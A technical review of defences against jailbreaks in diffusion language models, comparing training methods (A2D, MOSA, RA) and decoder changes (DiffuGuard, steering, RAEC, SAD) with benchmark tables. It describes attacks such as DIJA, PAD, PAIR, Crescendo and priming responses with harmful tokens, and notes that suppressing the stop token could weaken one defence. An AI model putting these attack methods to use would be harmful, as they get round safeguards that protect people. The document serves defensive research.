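The divergence is large partly because the base model almost never predicts end-of-text in the middle of a sentence. If A2D raises that probability from 0.01% to 90%, the divergence is about 8, whether or not the model should have stopped there. The test therefore shows that A2D changes predictions deep into a harmful response, but a model that stopped in the middle of every response, harmful or not, would do equally well. The 150 test prompts also came from BeaverTails, so the model may have trained on some of them, though with different responses.

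### The choice of stop token

A2D could in principle fill the blanks with any token. Jeung and colleagues tried three alternatives to end-of-text: a reserved symbol the model had never encountered, the common word "the", and the rarer word "claim". They measured usefulness with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and MBPP, a set of short programming tasks. The last two columns give attack success rates for PAIR, in which a second model keeps rewording the request, and DIJA, which supplies a harmful answer with blanks for the model to fill.

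| Stop token | MMLU | MBPP | PAIR | DIJA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-of-text | 63.2 | 38.0 | 12.5% | 1.3% |
| Reserved symbol | 60.5 | 31.4 | 13.8% | 3.1% |
| "the" | 55.7 | 31.0 | 15.0% | 3.1% |
| "claim" | 55.3 | 37.8 | 13.8% | 1.9% |

All four tokens protect the model about equally well, so the choice mainly affects usefulness. Jeung and colleagues suggest that end-of-text does the least damage because the model already generates it repeatedly as padding. That seems reasonable, but familiarity can't be the only factor, since the most common word did as badly on MMLU as the rare one. Perhaps both words did badly because they are used in ordinary sentences, unlike end-of-text and the reserved symbol.

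The same familiarity is known to make these models end their answers too early. *Rainbow Padding* (Kim, Jeon and colleagues, 2025), a study from the group that developed A2D, compared two ways of training LLaDA's base version. One used the usual end-of-text padding, and the other used a single end-of-text token followed by seven padding tokens in rotation. With 1,024 positions to fill, the model trained with the usual padding scored 0.9% on a set of competition maths problems, and its answers averaged 1.4 tokens. The other model scored 34.3%, with answers averaging 286 tokens.

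Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *VoidPadding*, worked out how the stops take over. Let F(i) be the share of training responses that end before position i. On a blank response, the model gives end-of-text a probability of about F(i) at position i, so it becomes the top prediction wherever F(i) is above one half. Say the decoder commits end-of-text from position r onwards. The probability at an earlier position then rises to

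$$P(\text{end at } i\mid \text{end from } r \text{ onwards})=\frac{F(i)}{F(r)}$$

If F(r) is just over one half, end-of-text is now the most likely token wherever F(i) is above about a quarter. Once the decoder commits those positions too, the threshold falls to about an eighth, and end-of-text tokens keep spreading to the left. The formula assumes that the model's predictions match the training frequencies exactly, but an experiment supports the general idea that committed end-of-text tokens lead to more of them. When Liu and colleagues stopped the model from attending to end-of-text tokens it had already committed, a response that had collapsed into end-of-text tokens became a correct answer.

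This spreading probably helps A2D. Its harmful training examples consist mostly of harmful words and masks, so they differ from a response that already contains several stop tokens. A model that has learned the usual padding pattern should still continue such a response with more stop tokens. But a mistaken stop token near the end of a long, harmless answer could spread in the same way.

Newer models may not use end-of-text as padding. Liu and colleagues' method gives padding its own token, which the decoder never writes, and uses end-of-text only once per response. That would make end-of-text a less natural choice for A2D. The results for the reserved symbol suggest that an unfamiliar token would still work but would make the model somewhat less useful.

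### The stop probability as an alarm

The model calculates a probability for end-of-text at every step, so after A2D training this probability can be used to detect harmful content. It is high from the start for an openly harmful request, but for a disguised one it can start low and rise sharply once the response turns harmful. In one example, the request dictated a compliant opening sentence, and the model wrote that sentence followed only by end-of-text tokens.

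Jeung and colleagues interpret the end-of-text probability as the model's estimate that the response is harmful. This leaves out the ordinary reason for end-of-text, which is that the answer is over. Let h be the probability that a response with these visible words is harmful, and g the usual probability of end-of-text at that position in a safe response. The prediction that minimises the loss is then

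$$p(\text{end})=h+(1-h)\,g$$

Near the start of a response, g is close to zero and the alarm works as intended. Later in the response, a position might have a 60% chance of being padding, and the alarm would read 61% even if the chance of harm were only 2%.

For early rejection, Jeung and colleagues use only the leftmost masked position in the first step, because a harmless reply may be one word long but is rarely empty. If the probability there exceeds a threshold, the software returns nothing and skips the remaining steps. On LLaDA 1.5, a threshold of 0.9 made refusals of 520 harmful requests 6 times faster, and the model refused 1.6% of a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous. A threshold of 0.8 made refusals 19.3 times faster but modestly increased mistaken refusals.

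These speed-ups mostly depend on how many requests the alarm catches, because a caught request takes one pass through the network and any other takes the full run. If the figures compare total time, the alarm caught about 84% of the harmful requests at 0.9 and 95% at 0.8. The model may still stop partway through the others. Harmless requests get no faster, so a service with few harmful requests would save little time.

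A2D also needs the decoder to be able to choose end-of-text, but operators have a reason to suppress that token. When Liu and colleagues banned it for LLaDA and had the model fill 512 positions as one block, accuracy on grade-school maths rose from 28.4% to 70.7%. According to Kim and colleagues, LLaDA 1.5's developers also lowered the token's probability during decoding. Jeung and colleagues interpret A2D as leaving the proportions among all other tokens unchanged, so with end-of-text banned the model would presumably write much the same harmful answer as it would without A2D. They found that requests telling the model not to stop did not weaken the defence, but those tests don't show what happens when the decoder suppresses the token. An operator who wants to suppress it should at least check the alarm first.

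### MOSA and the middle of the response

In *Where to Start Alignment?*, Xie, Song and Luo (2025) propose a different target for training, the middle of a response. They argue that it matters more for safety than the opening and that attackers can hardly reach it.

For the first claim, they inserted phrases into LLaDA's responses to 100 harmful questions. They used phrases of agreement at the start and phrases that introduce a further step at the 40th, 80th, 120th and 160th tokens. The later the phrase was inserted, the more often the response was harmful. After an agreeable opening the model often went back to refusing, but a phrase in the middle could make it abandon a refusal it had already begun.

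For the second claim, Xie and colleagues used the model's weights to tune requests so that a chosen phrase would appear in the response. This worked 33% of the time at the first token and 2% at the thirtieth. They attribute the difference to the order in which LLaDA writes. Over 32 steps, the average position of newly committed tokens moved steadily from left to right for both harmless and harmful requests. Dream and MMaDA had the same tendency.

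However, that order depends on the decoder. With random re-masking, the average position would stay roughly constant, so the protection may not extend to every decoding order. The protection also doesn't apply to attackers who can write part of the response themselves. Xie and colleagues assume an attacker who can only send requests.

MOSA trains on 3,000 harmful requests. At each step it picks a refusal sentence s⁺ and a harmful continuation s⁻ from prepared lists. It tries each sentence at every place between the 20th and 60th tokens of the response, adds up the log-probabilities of the sentence's tokens, and keeps the best total. The reward is the difference:

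$$R=\max_k\sum_j\log p_\theta\big(s^+_j\text{ at }k+j\big)-\max_k\sum_j\log p_\theta\big(s^-_j\text{ at }k+j\big)$$

Training maximises this reward minus a penalty for drifting from the original model. The reward levelled off between 15 and 18 after about 500 steps. A reward of 15 means the model gives the refusal, in its best place, about 3.3 million times the probability of the harmful sentence. Each refusal ends with an end-of-text token, so the answer should stop within about 60 tokens even if its opening complies.

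Xie and colleagues compared MOSA with the same training applied to the opening of the response. The table gives attack success rates, averaged over eight attacks that change only the request. Xie and colleagues' own GPT-based judge graded the results.

| Added training | LLaDA, AdvBench | LLaDA, HarmBench | Dream, AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.3% | 73.9% | 64.3% |
| Refusals at the start | 29.6% | 29.9% | 25.9% |
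| Refusals in the middle (MOSA) | 6.8% | 8.2% | 5.9% |

The gap between the last two rows is the best evidence for MOSA, because the rows differ only in the position of the refusal. When Xie and colleagues redirected three of the attacks at the middle of LLaDA's responses, success rates stayed at around 4% to 5%. MOSA did worst against two attacks that hide the purpose of the request, which succeeded 8% to 15% of the time on LLaDA. Xie and colleagues attribute this to a lack of well-disguised requests in the training data.

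In some of MOSA's successes against attacks, the model begins to comply, writes a refusal mid-response, and then becomes incoherent, so the output is safe in the sense that it is unusable.

MOSA slightly lowered LLaDA's scores on the three benchmarks that Xie and colleagues tried, from 69.8 to 68.3 in grade-school maths, from 66.4 to 65.9 on MMLU, and from 32.8 to 30.4 in programming. It is slightly surprising that the drops were so small, because the training includes no harmless requests and the drift penalty applies only to responses to harmful ones.

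### Is the middle really the most important part?

Later measurements by Wang and colleagues suggest that the opening matters more. When LLaDA and Dream refuse, words like "sorry" are most often the top prediction in the first 8% of steps and the first 2% to 8% of positions. Wang and colleagues also found that their compliant phrase did less damage the later it came, the opposite of what Xie and colleagues found.

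The two studies conflict here, though the phrases may explain much of the conflict. Xie and colleagues changed the wording along with the position, and Yamabe and Sakuma found that step-like words suppress refusals more than plain agreement does. But that effect can't explain why harm kept rising from the 40th token to the 160th, because the kind of phrase stayed the same over that range.

A phrase like "the next step is" implies that earlier steps come before it, so placing it later gives the model more blanks to fill with those steps. Wang and colleagues' phrase introduced steps that would come after it, so placing it later left less room for them. If this explains the difference, the danger depends on how much of the response a phrase leads the model to treat as instructions, and the most dangerous position varies by phrase. Testing both phrases at every position, with the same response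 length and judge, would check this.

The conflict doesn't undermine MOSA as a method, because Wang and colleagues measured where existing models refuse, while MOSA adds refusals where those models rarely have them. If an attack already controls the start of a response, a later refusal may still prevent a harmful response, though it will probably be less effective than one at the start. When Wang and colleagues fixed a refusal at the start of the LLaDA base model's responses, 7.7% were harmful. That rose to 16.6% with the refusal an eighth of the way in, and to 35.1% with it a quarter of the way in. In a response of 128 tokens, MOSA's window begins about a sixth of the way in.

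A bigger weakness is that MOSA trains only from blank responses. It makes a refusal in the middle probable while the opening is still blank, but a decoder that works roughly from left to right fills in the opening first. If that opening complies with the harmful request, the model is in a state that its MOSA training didn't cover. Yamabe and Sakuma point out this gap, and in their tests MOSA gave only limited protection once the response contained harmful words.

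### Stopping versus recovering

The three methods differ in where training starts and in what they teach the model to write.

| Method | Starting point in training | What the model learns to write | Contaminated states in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2D | A harmful answer with any share of it masked | End-of-text in every blank | Yes, at every level |
| MOSA | A blank response | A fixed refusal in the middle | No |
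| RA | A harmful answer with a growing number of words visible | Whatever the reward model scores highly | Yes, up to a chosen maximum |

Stop tokens can fill the blanks around any set of words, so a state with 96 harmful tokens is no harder to finish than one with four. A2D therefore needs no schedule from easy to hard states, and no reward model that the training could exploit. MOSA's refusals, by contrast, need several blanks in a row. If half the tokens in a response are already fixed at random, a given stretch of eight positions is entirely blank less than 0.5% of the time.

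Stopping is also the natural response when someone supplies a harmful document with one sentence left blank. A2D can leave the blank unfilled, while RA has to make up a harmless sentence that fits.

Stopping gives the user less, however. In the scam email example from the previous section, RA could reward a warning about suspicious links, but an A2D model that stopped would leave only the scattered words already there. The difference matters most when the model mistakes a harmless request for a harmful one. A model trained with RA can still give a cautious partial answer, whereas an A2D model may break off mid-sentence without explanation.

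RA's objective allows the model to stop mid-answer. If most of a harmful answer is already in place, filling the rest with stop tokens may be the best ending, and is certainly better than the meaningless text that RA produced when its starting states were too hard. RA can only reinforce endings that the model sometimes writes, but a model first trained with A2D would stop often enough for RA to reinforce stopping. The reward model would also have to score an unfinished answer above a fluent harmful one. Neither study tried A2D followed by RA.

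## Letting the model revise committed tokens

Much of the difficulty in recovery training comes from the rule that committed tokens never change. A decoder that could revise them might make RA and A2D unnecessary, and changing a decoder takes much less compute than retraining a model. In tests so far, such decoders lower the rate of harmful answers, but the strongest attacks often still succeed more than half the time. This seems to be mainly because the tokens the decoder keeps lead the model to write the harmful ones again.

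### Overwriting and re-masking

LLaDA2.1 can overwrite its own text. At each step, the model makes a top prediction v for every position in the current block, including those it has already filled. Bie and colleagues set two confidence thresholds, one for filling a blank and one for replacing a word:

$$x^i \leftarrow v^i \quad\text{if}\quad \begin{cases} x^i=\text{mask and } p_\theta(v^i\mid x)>\tau_{\text{mask}},\ \text{or}\\ x^i\ne \text{mask},\ x^i\neq v^i \text{ and } p_\theta(v^i\mid x)>\tau_{\text{edit}}\end{cases}$$

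They taught the model to edit by replacing some tokens in its training texts with random ones and having it restore the originals. Their main aim was speed, since a decoder can accept less certain predictions if it can fix mistakes later. The reported results cover 33 benchmarks, none of which include harmful requests, so they don't show whether editing helps a model recover after harmful content appears in its output.

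Overwriting fails when the model assigns a low probability to the current word but no replacement has a high enough probability. *Targeted Remasking* (Yao, 2026) gives the example "He felt very purple". LLaDA2.1-mini gave "purple" a probability of 0.00002, but the best alternative, "sad", got only 0.12. With an editing threshold of 0.5, that is too low to replace "purple".

In a companion paper, *Remask, Don't Replace* (Yao, 2026), the decoder checks only the current token's probability. If it falls below 0.7, the decoder masks the token again and fills the gap in a later step. To prevent endless loops, the decoder can re-mask each position at most three times, and at most half of the eligible positions in one step. Compared with overwriting, re-masking improved LLaDA2.1-mini's scores on 15 of 17 benchmarks, mostly by less than two points, and took 2.0 to 3.1 times as many passes through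 the network.

### Why harmful text may never look doubtful

Both rules test whether a token fits the rest of the draft. This is a sensible way to find a wrong digit in a calculation, but a harmful word fits a harmful answer. Suppose most of a scam email is already in place. The word "link" might have a probability of 0.9, so a re-masking threshold of 0.7 would keep it. If the model had also committed the word "sorry", that word might have a probability of 0.01, and the decoder would erase it, which could remove the start of a recovery.

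A harmful answer also tends to become more probable as more of it is in place, which makes its tokens look less doubtful. Yao describes the same problem with ordinary errors, where wrong tokens bias the predictions around them and can form a self-reinforcing cycle. One of Yao's detectors treats a rise in a token's probability as a sign that the token is right.

Doubt-based revision is most likely to work very early, when the draft holds one or two harmful tokens and the model is still likely to refuse. This stage may be short, because in LLaDA four random harmful tokens were enough to bring the probability of a stock refusal close to zero.

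### Checking for harm instead of doubt

DiffuGuard, by Li and colleagues, changes the decoder in two ways. First, it adds randomness to the choice of which predictions to keep. At step n of N, each prediction gets the score

$$(1-\alpha_n)\,p_i+\alpha_n R_i,\qquad \alpha_n=\alpha_0\Big(1-\frac{n-1}{N-1}\Big)$$

where p_i is the model's confidence, R_i is a random number between 0 and 1, and the decoder keeps the predictions with the highest scores. If a refusal word has a confidence of 0.80 and a compliance word has 0.85, ordinary confidence-based decoding always prefers the second. With α at 0.3, the refusal word wins about 39% of the time. The randomness fades to zero by the last step, so it does less damage to the wording than randomness throughout would.

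The second change is a check followed by a repair. The software compares the model's average internal states on the harmful request alone and on the same request with the attack wrapped around it. If the difference exceeds a threshold, the decoder remasks a random share of the tokens in the first block and regenerates them, banning the original token at each remasked position. It does this only for the first block.

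The check requires the software to separate the underlying request from the attack. Researchers can do this because they built the attack, but a company receives only the finished message. The formula also uses the model's internal state at the first step, so it measures how far the attack has shifted the model's starting point, not whether the finished block is harmful.

DiffuGuard's headline result is a drop in the average attack success rate from 47.9% to 14.7% across six attacks and four models, achieved with a safety reminder added to the system prompt. DiffuGuard alone lowered the rate to 27.8%, and averaging the published results for the reminder alone gives 33.1%.

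DiffuGuard's repair step provides most of its protection against attacks that write part of the response. One such attack, DIJA, supplies a harmful answer with blanks for the model to fill in. It succeeded against LLaDA 98.7% of the time without a defence and 51.9% of the time with DiffuGuard. The rate rose to 98.1% when the repair step was removed, but stayed at 51.9% when the randomness was removed instead.

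Later tests by other groups were less favourable. *Adaptive Steering and Remasking for Safe Generation in Diffusion Language Models* found that DiffuGuard lowered LLaDA's average over three attacks from 41.4% to 33.5% but raised Dream's from 18.5% to 42.2%. In *The Safety-Aware Denoiser for Text Diffusion Models*, Yusuf, Jiang and Park (2026) tested DiffuGuard on Dream with two sets of harmful requests. It cut DIJA's success rate from 84.6% to 6.0% on AdvBench, the set Li and colleagues had used for this attack, but only from 84.0% to 81.0% on JBB-Behaviors. DiffuGuard's settings may therefore suit one set of requests much better than another.

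### Steering, then erasing

The defence in *Adaptive Steering and Remasking for Safe Generation in Diffusion Language Models* adjusts the model's internal state as it writes. The researchers first computed the average difference between the model's internal states for harmful and harmless requests, and between its states for refusals and compliant answers. During generation, the first difference provides a danger score s, which sets the strength of the intervention:

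$$g=\mathrm{clip}\Big(\frac{s-\tau}{\delta},\,0,\,1\Big)$$

The intervention is off below the threshold τ and at full strength above τ + δ. The software adds the second difference, scaled by g, to the internal state at every masked position, which pushes the next predictions towards refusal.

After the first block of 32 tokens, a small classifier checks the model's internal state for signs of harm. If it finds any, the decoder masks the whole block again, along with 80% of the user's request, and regenerates both with steering. Masking the request is drastic, but the results suggest it is necessary. The DIJA attack succeeded against LLaDA 85.5% of the time with no defence and 63.4% with the full method. When the decoder left the request intact, the rate was 82.0%, so regenerating the model's own text with steering helped little while the attacker's text remained.

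The full method cut the success rate from 32.7% to 0.7% for an attack that adds a fixed passage to the request. On Dream, the average success rate over three attacks fell only from 18.5% to 17.3%.

The timing of the check matters too. In tests on Dream, DIJA succeeded 59.3% of the time when the check came a quarter of the way through generation and 76% when it came at the end. One check added about 20% to the computation on LLaDA. Checking after every block added 39% and lowered DIJA's success rate there from 59.3% to 52.6%.

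The same study tracked committed tokens whose internal state resembled that of harmful requests. After 32 steps, 80% of these tokens still looked harmful when the attack succeeded, compared with 64% when it failed. Later text alone therefore usually doesn't remove the harmful signal. But because the two rates are close, a lasting signal is a poor predictor of whether the final answer will be harmful.

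### Committing different words in the first place

Two other methods keep the rule that committed tokens stay, and try to get safer tokens committed. Wang and colleagues call theirs Refusal-Aware Early Commitment (RAEC). It tries to save the refusal words that LLaDA often predicts but rarely commits in unsafe answers. In the early steps, RAEC adds up the probabilities of a set of refusal words at each of the leading positions. It commits the likeliest of them if three conditions hold for three steps in a row:

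- the total exceeds a threshold;
- it beats the total for compliance words by a set margin;
- at least one refusal word is among the model's top predictions.

The gains were modest. On HarmBench requests, the share of harmful answers fell from 28.8% to 23.3% for LLaDA and from 10.0% to 5.3% for Dream, with little change in maths scores. On StrongREJECT, LLaDA's rate rose slightly, from 1.3% to 1.6%. RAEC also seems poorly suited to contaminated states, because it can only commit a refusal word that the model is still predicting.

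The Safety-Aware Denoiser (SAD), by Yusuf and colleagues, pushes the model's predictions away from a collection of unsafe texts. At each early step, it compares the draft with every text in the collection and takes a weighted average of their words at each position, with the closest matches counting most. Call this average u(v) for word v. The new probability is

$$p_{\text{new}}(v)\;\propto\;p(v)\left(\frac{p(v)}{u(v)}\right)^{\beta}$$

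where β is larger when the draft resembles the collection. Suppose β is 1 and the model gives two words a probability of 0.2 each. If the unsafe texts give the first 0.4 and the second 0.05, the second becomes eight times as likely as the first.

SAD is derived from an exact formula for removing unsafe texts from what a model has learned. The formula requires a perfect model and a complete list of unsafe texts. SAD instead uses about 1,000 examples and several approximations, so Yusuf and colleagues write that the method is "not a safety certificate".

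On the WildJailbreak requests, SAD cut the success rate of PAD, an attack that fixes text at several points in LLaDA's response, from 45.6% to 29.6%. DIJA's success rate hardly changed, from 59.5% to 57.4%. Adding SAD to DiffuGuard gave a similar pattern.

On requests sent without either attack, SAD also cut LLaDA's refusals from 87.4% to 6.6%, although HarmBench's judge rated slightly fewer answers harmful than before. The model apparently engages with the topic harmlessly instead of refusing. But on a different set of requests, Llama Guard 3 rated 11.8% of answers harmful when SAD was added to DiffuGuard, up from 4.6%. Yusuf and colleagues suspect that the change in style affected the ratings, but they can't rule out that the answers are more harmful.

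The table compares the four methods against DIJA on LLaDA, using each study's own tests.

| Method | Reopens committed tokens | Requests | No defence | With the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffuGuard alone | Part of the first block | AdvBench | 98.7% | 51.9% |
| Steering and re-masking | First block and most of the request | JBB-Behaviors | 85.5% | 63.4% |
| SAD | No | JBB-Behaviors | 78.0% | 72.0% |
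| RAEC | No | JBB-Behaviors | 8.0% | 6.0% |

RAEC's starting rate of 8.0% is far below the others. The choice of judge doesn't explain the gap, because Yusuf and colleagues also used Llama Guard 3 on the same requests and got 67%. Wang and colleagues probably ran a much weaker version of the attack, so their results are weak evidence of how RAEC would perform against the full version.

None of these methods comes close to the 1.3% that Jeung and colleagues reported for DIJA after A2D training. The set-ups differ, but the gap is large enough that decoding changes don't look like a replacement for training. All four methods also depend on the operator's software, so anyone who downloads an open model can run it with the standard decoder instead.

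### How much the decoder has to erase

Liao and Li's question-answering experiments help explain why partial repairs have so little effect. When correct evidence arrived at step 20 of 32, reopening both the reasoning and the answer four steps later gave 96.7% accuracy, while reopening only the answer gave 55.6%.

To check that the reasoning was responsible, they took drafts whose evidence supported the right answer, replaced the reasoning with text written under false evidence, and let the model fill in the answer again. Accuracy fell from 70.4% to 54.0%. Shuffling the words of the replacement text considerably reduced how much it shifted the model towards the false answer, so the effect depends on coherent text and not only on which words are present.

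In a smaller test with two models, reopening the answer and the most influential 75% of the reasoning words for revision gave 70% accuracy, compared with 46% for reopening the answer alone and 99% for reopening everything. The results vary by model. When the models wrote short answers instead of choosing from a list, reopening the reasoning raised LLaDA's accuracy from 8% to 54% but Dream's only from 65% to 66%.

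None of these questions was harmful, so the results may not apply to harmful drafts. If they do, the rest of the draft could lead the model to rewrite the worst sentence after the decoder erased it. Yamabe and Sakuma's figures give a rough idea of how thorough the decoder would have to be. With 16 harmful tokens in the draft, LLaDA gives a harmful answer 89% of the time. If the decoder erased 12 of them, the rate could still be 44%, and if it erased all but one, the rate could be 17%. These estimates are optimistic because they assume that the decoder also erases everything the model wrote in response to the harmful tokens.

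Erasing the whole response avoids the problem, but it means starting again. In Liao and Li's short-answer test, all three models did about as well after a full reset as when they received the evidence in the question and wrote a new response. A reset is valuable for safety if the harmful tokens entered the response only once, since LLaDA rarely answers plain harmful requests from a blank response. It is much less useful if the attack is in the request itself, which is also a weakness of resets in left-to-right models. If a user supplies a document with gaps to fill, the software can't erase the document without abandoning the task.

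Reopening text can also make a good answer worse. When Liao and Li supplied false evidence, the model followed it in 90.0% of fully reopened responses, and accuracy fell to 8.7%. Under the standard decoder, late evidence neither helped nor hurt. The rule that prevents a model from revising a harmful answer therefore also protects a refusal it has already committed. If a system reopened its drafts whenever new material arrived, such as a web page, an attacker who controlled that page would have another chance to change the answer.

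### Combining revision with recovery training

None of the four safety studies tested its decoder on a model trained with RA or A2D, so it is unclear how well the approaches work together. Their weaknesses seem complementary. RA works less well when too many harmful words are fixed in place, and re-masking could remove some of them. Re-masking needs a way to recognise harmful text that fits its context, and A2D's alarm might provide one. The decoder could re-mask part of the draft whenever the model's probability of stopping jumped.

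Revision could also cause problems. An A2D model might fill the reopened positions with end-of-text tokens, which would be safe but no more helpful than before. RA's training states contain only words from a harmful answer, so an RA model may not handle a revising decoder's drafts, which would mix harmful words, parts of a refusal and newly opened gaps.

Training the revision itself might work better. LLaDA2.1 learns to edit by undoing random errors, and the same exercise on a harmful text would teach it to restore the harmful words. Developers could instead give the model harmful drafts and train it to replace or re-mask the words that make the answer harmful. Yao describes an existing method, PRISM, that trains a small added component to score each visible token for re-masking. Training such a component to find harm instead of mistakes would be a natural next experiment.

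## How recovery is tested and what the tests show

A test of recovery training needs harmful requests, an attack and a judge. Yamabe and Sakuma ran most of their tests on the 100 requests in JBB-Behaviors and added 50 of the 520 requests in AdvBench, which are blunter. In their results, undefended LLaDA failed more often on AdvBench than on JBB-Behaviors when four or more harmful tokens were inserted at random, although they describe AdvBench as the easier set to refuse. Jeung and colleagues mainly used the first 160 of HarmBench's 400 standard requests.

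Testers can control the difficulty by choosing the intervention step, since each further step adds one harmful token. They can't do this with attacks such as PAD and DIJA, whose success depends on the wording and positions that the attacker picks. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) have since reused the same test in *Why Jailbreaks Succeed in Diffusion Language Models*, at steps 1 and 8, with all 400 HarmBench requests and all 520 from AdvBench.

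For models trained with RA, recovery depends on the share of the response that harmful tokens fill, so these models fail at earlier steps when responses are shorter. In the results below, step 16 means that one eighth of a 128-token response is already set.

### How much 100 requests can settle

Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 8 out of 100 requests. Another 100 requests of the same kind might have produced 5 harmful answers, or 13. The Wilson interval gives the range of underlying rates that fit an observed rate p̂ on n requests:

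$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\;\pm\; z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

For 95% confidence, z is 1.96. Some examples:

| Harmful answers | Requests | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0% | 0% to 3.7% |
| 8 | 100 | 8% | 4.1% to 15.0% |
| 51 | 100 | 51% | 41.3% to 60.6% |
| 77 | 100 | 77% | 67.8% to 84.2% |
| 3 | 50 | 6% | 2.1% to 16.2% |
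| 32 | 400 | 8% | 5.7% to 11.1% |

A model that passes all 100 test requests could still fail as often as one time in 27. When two models score near 50% on 100 requests each, their scores must differ by about 14 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, or somewhat less if they are compared request by request. These figures assume that the requests are a random sample of the ones that matter, which is not true of hand-picked sets.

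Yamabe and Sakuma ran their JBB-Behaviors tests three times and report the standard deviation, which is only 1.5 points for RA at step 16. Because every run used the same 100 requests, this figure excludes the variation that would come from choosing different requests, so the results look more certain than they are.

*Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (2026), a study of left-to-right models, reports uncertainty more carefully, with a Wilson interval for each HarmBench score and an interval for each change. Preference training raised one model's ASR by 12.1 points (interval 7.7 to 16.4). A control run with shuffled labels had no detectable effect on ASR, with a rise of 1 point (interval −2 to 4).

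### Recovery from harmful tokens

The table compares RA on LLaDA with the original model, with MOSA, and with the version of RA that always starts from a blank response. GPT-4o judged the responses to the JBB-Behaviors requests.

| Test | Original | MOSA | Blank-start version | RA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 2.0% | 0.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Intervention at step 1 | 17.3% | 6.0% | 7.3% | 0.0% |
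| Step 4 | 44.0% | 24.0% | 22.0% | 1.3% |
| Step 8 | 68.7% | 46.0% | 49.0% | 3.0% |
| Step 16 | 88.7% | 79.7% | 76.7% | 8.3% |
| Step 32 | 96.7% | 94.7% | 92.3% | 50.7% |
| PAD (fixes text at several points) | 67.3% | 32.3% | 40.7% | 1.0% |
| DIJA (supplies an answer with blanks) | 92.0% | 86.7% | 82.3% | 35.7% |
| Request tuned with the model's gradients | 58.0% | 28.0% | 25.0% | 11.3% |

At step 16, RA cuts the rate of harmful answers from 88.7% to 8.3%, a drop far too large to be sampling error. MOSA and the blank-start version both stay above 75%, and 100 requests are too few to tell which of them is better. At step 32, RA still fails half of the time.

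The results were reasonably consistent in other tests. On LLaDA 1.5, RA's rate was 7.3% at step 16 and 43.0% at step 32. For LLaDA on the AdvBench sample, the rates at the same steps were 6% and 60%.

PAD and DIJA test generalisation better than the intervention steps do, because they fix whole phrases in place, while RA trains on scattered tokens. PAD succeeded 1.0% of the time against RA, which shows that recovery carries over to whole phrases, at least when there are only a few. DIJA, which supplies much more text, still succeeded 35.7% of the time.

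### What the blank-start comparison proves

The blank-start version differs from RA only in that its intervention step stays at 0. It uses the same reward model, algorithm and number of training steps, and draws its requests from the same dataset. It lowered LLaDA's rate at step 16 by 12 points, while RA lowered it by 80. So reinforcement learning with a safety reward isn't enough to fix the priming vulnerability, and most of RA's improvement comes from starting in contaminated states.

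The blank-start version fails on only 1.7% of plain requests, so a test without inserted tokens would have missed the problem.

The comparison is limited because the test at step 16 builds its contaminated states with the same re-masking routine used in RA's training. RA was therefore trained on this kind of problem, though with different requests and harmful answers. The comparison also can't show that reinforcement learning is necessary, because both versions use it.

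Comparisons with the other baselines are harder to interpret because Yamabe and Sakuma trained MOSA, supervised fine-tuning and DPO on a different dataset from RA's. These methods therefore differ from RA in more than the starting point. At step 16, supervised fine-tuning scored 87.7% and DPO 81.7%.

DPO does expose the model to contaminated states, because estimating the probability of an unsafe response means masking only part of it. Training makes the masked harmful words less probable but never shows the model what to write in their place. DPO's poor score may mean that exposure to contaminated states helps little unless the model is also trained to produce safe answers from them. This explanation is tentative because another group got much better results from DPO, as described below.

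### Weaker results on MMaDA

RA did much worse on MMaDA, the model that answers most harmful requests even without an attack. MMaDA's rate of harmful answers fell from 98.3% to 34.3% at step 16, but only from 99.0% to 79.3% at step 32. The DIJA attack still succeeded 70.0% of the time. On the AdvBench sample, RA failed 92% of the time at step 32.

Both versions of the training taught MMaDA to refuse. On plain requests, the rate of harmful answers fell from 79.7% to 3.3% with RA and to 2.0% with the blank-start version. At step 1, the rate was 6.3% for both. RA did better only when there were more harmful tokens. At step 16, its rate was 34.3%, compared with 80.7% for the blank-start version.

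Part of the trouble may be that RA can only reinforce safe endings that the model sometimes writes. Before training, MMaDA gives a safe answer from only 1.7% of the states at step 16. At that rate, about 90% of groups of six would contain no safe ending, compared with about half for LLaDA. The gradual schedule should help, but MMaDA has to learn both to refuse and to recover in the same 2,500 training steps.

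### Attacks that only change the request

Most attackers can't alter the response and control only the request. Yamabe and Sakuma tested three attacks of this kind, each using a second language model to write the messages. RA's training included no similar attacks.

| Attack on LLaDA | Original | MOSA | Blank-start version | RA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR (rewords the request) | 44.3% | 27.3% | 26.3% | 10.0% |
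| Crescendo (a conversation over several turns) | 81.3% | 66.3% | 71.3% | 45.0% |
| ReNeLLM (disguises the request as another task) | 92.7% | 77.7% | 75.7% | 72.3% |

RA clearly beats the blank-start version against PAIR and Crescendo, so practice with contaminated states helps against attacks that insert nothing. The evidence on ReNeLLM is mixed. On JBB-Behaviors, RA's three-point lead could easily be due to chance. On the AdvBench sample, ReNeLLM succeeded 96% of the time against the blank-start version and 56% against RA, a gap too large to be due to chance even with 50 requests.

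These are improvements, but Crescendo still succeeds 45% of the time, so the model needs other safeguards as well. On MMaDA, RA lowered PAIR's success rate from 98.0% to 46.3% and Crescendo's from 93.0% to 55.3%, but ReNeLLM's rose from 79.3% to 81.7%.

### Do harmful words have to surface?

Yamabe and Sakuma suggest that this transfer occurs because a harmful answer requires harmful tokens at some step, whatever the attack. A model trained with RA may fail to refuse a disguised request at first, but once those tokens appear, it can detect the harm and return to a safe answer.

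Harmful tokens appear during generation almost by definition, because a harmful text consists of tokens that the decoder committed along the way. The experiments don't directly test whether the model then detects these tokens and returns to a safe answer. RA might instead make the model less likely to produce harmful tokens from the first step.

The blank-start comparison may be only weak evidence against that alternative. Training from blank responses should also make a model wary, but LLaDA already gives safe answers to about 98% of plain harmful requests, so it has little left to learn from blank responses about whether to refuse. Contaminated states keep producing both good and bad endings, so the model may keep learning about harmful requests under RA long after it would have stopped under blank-start training. That could strengthen refusals everywhere, including at the first step.

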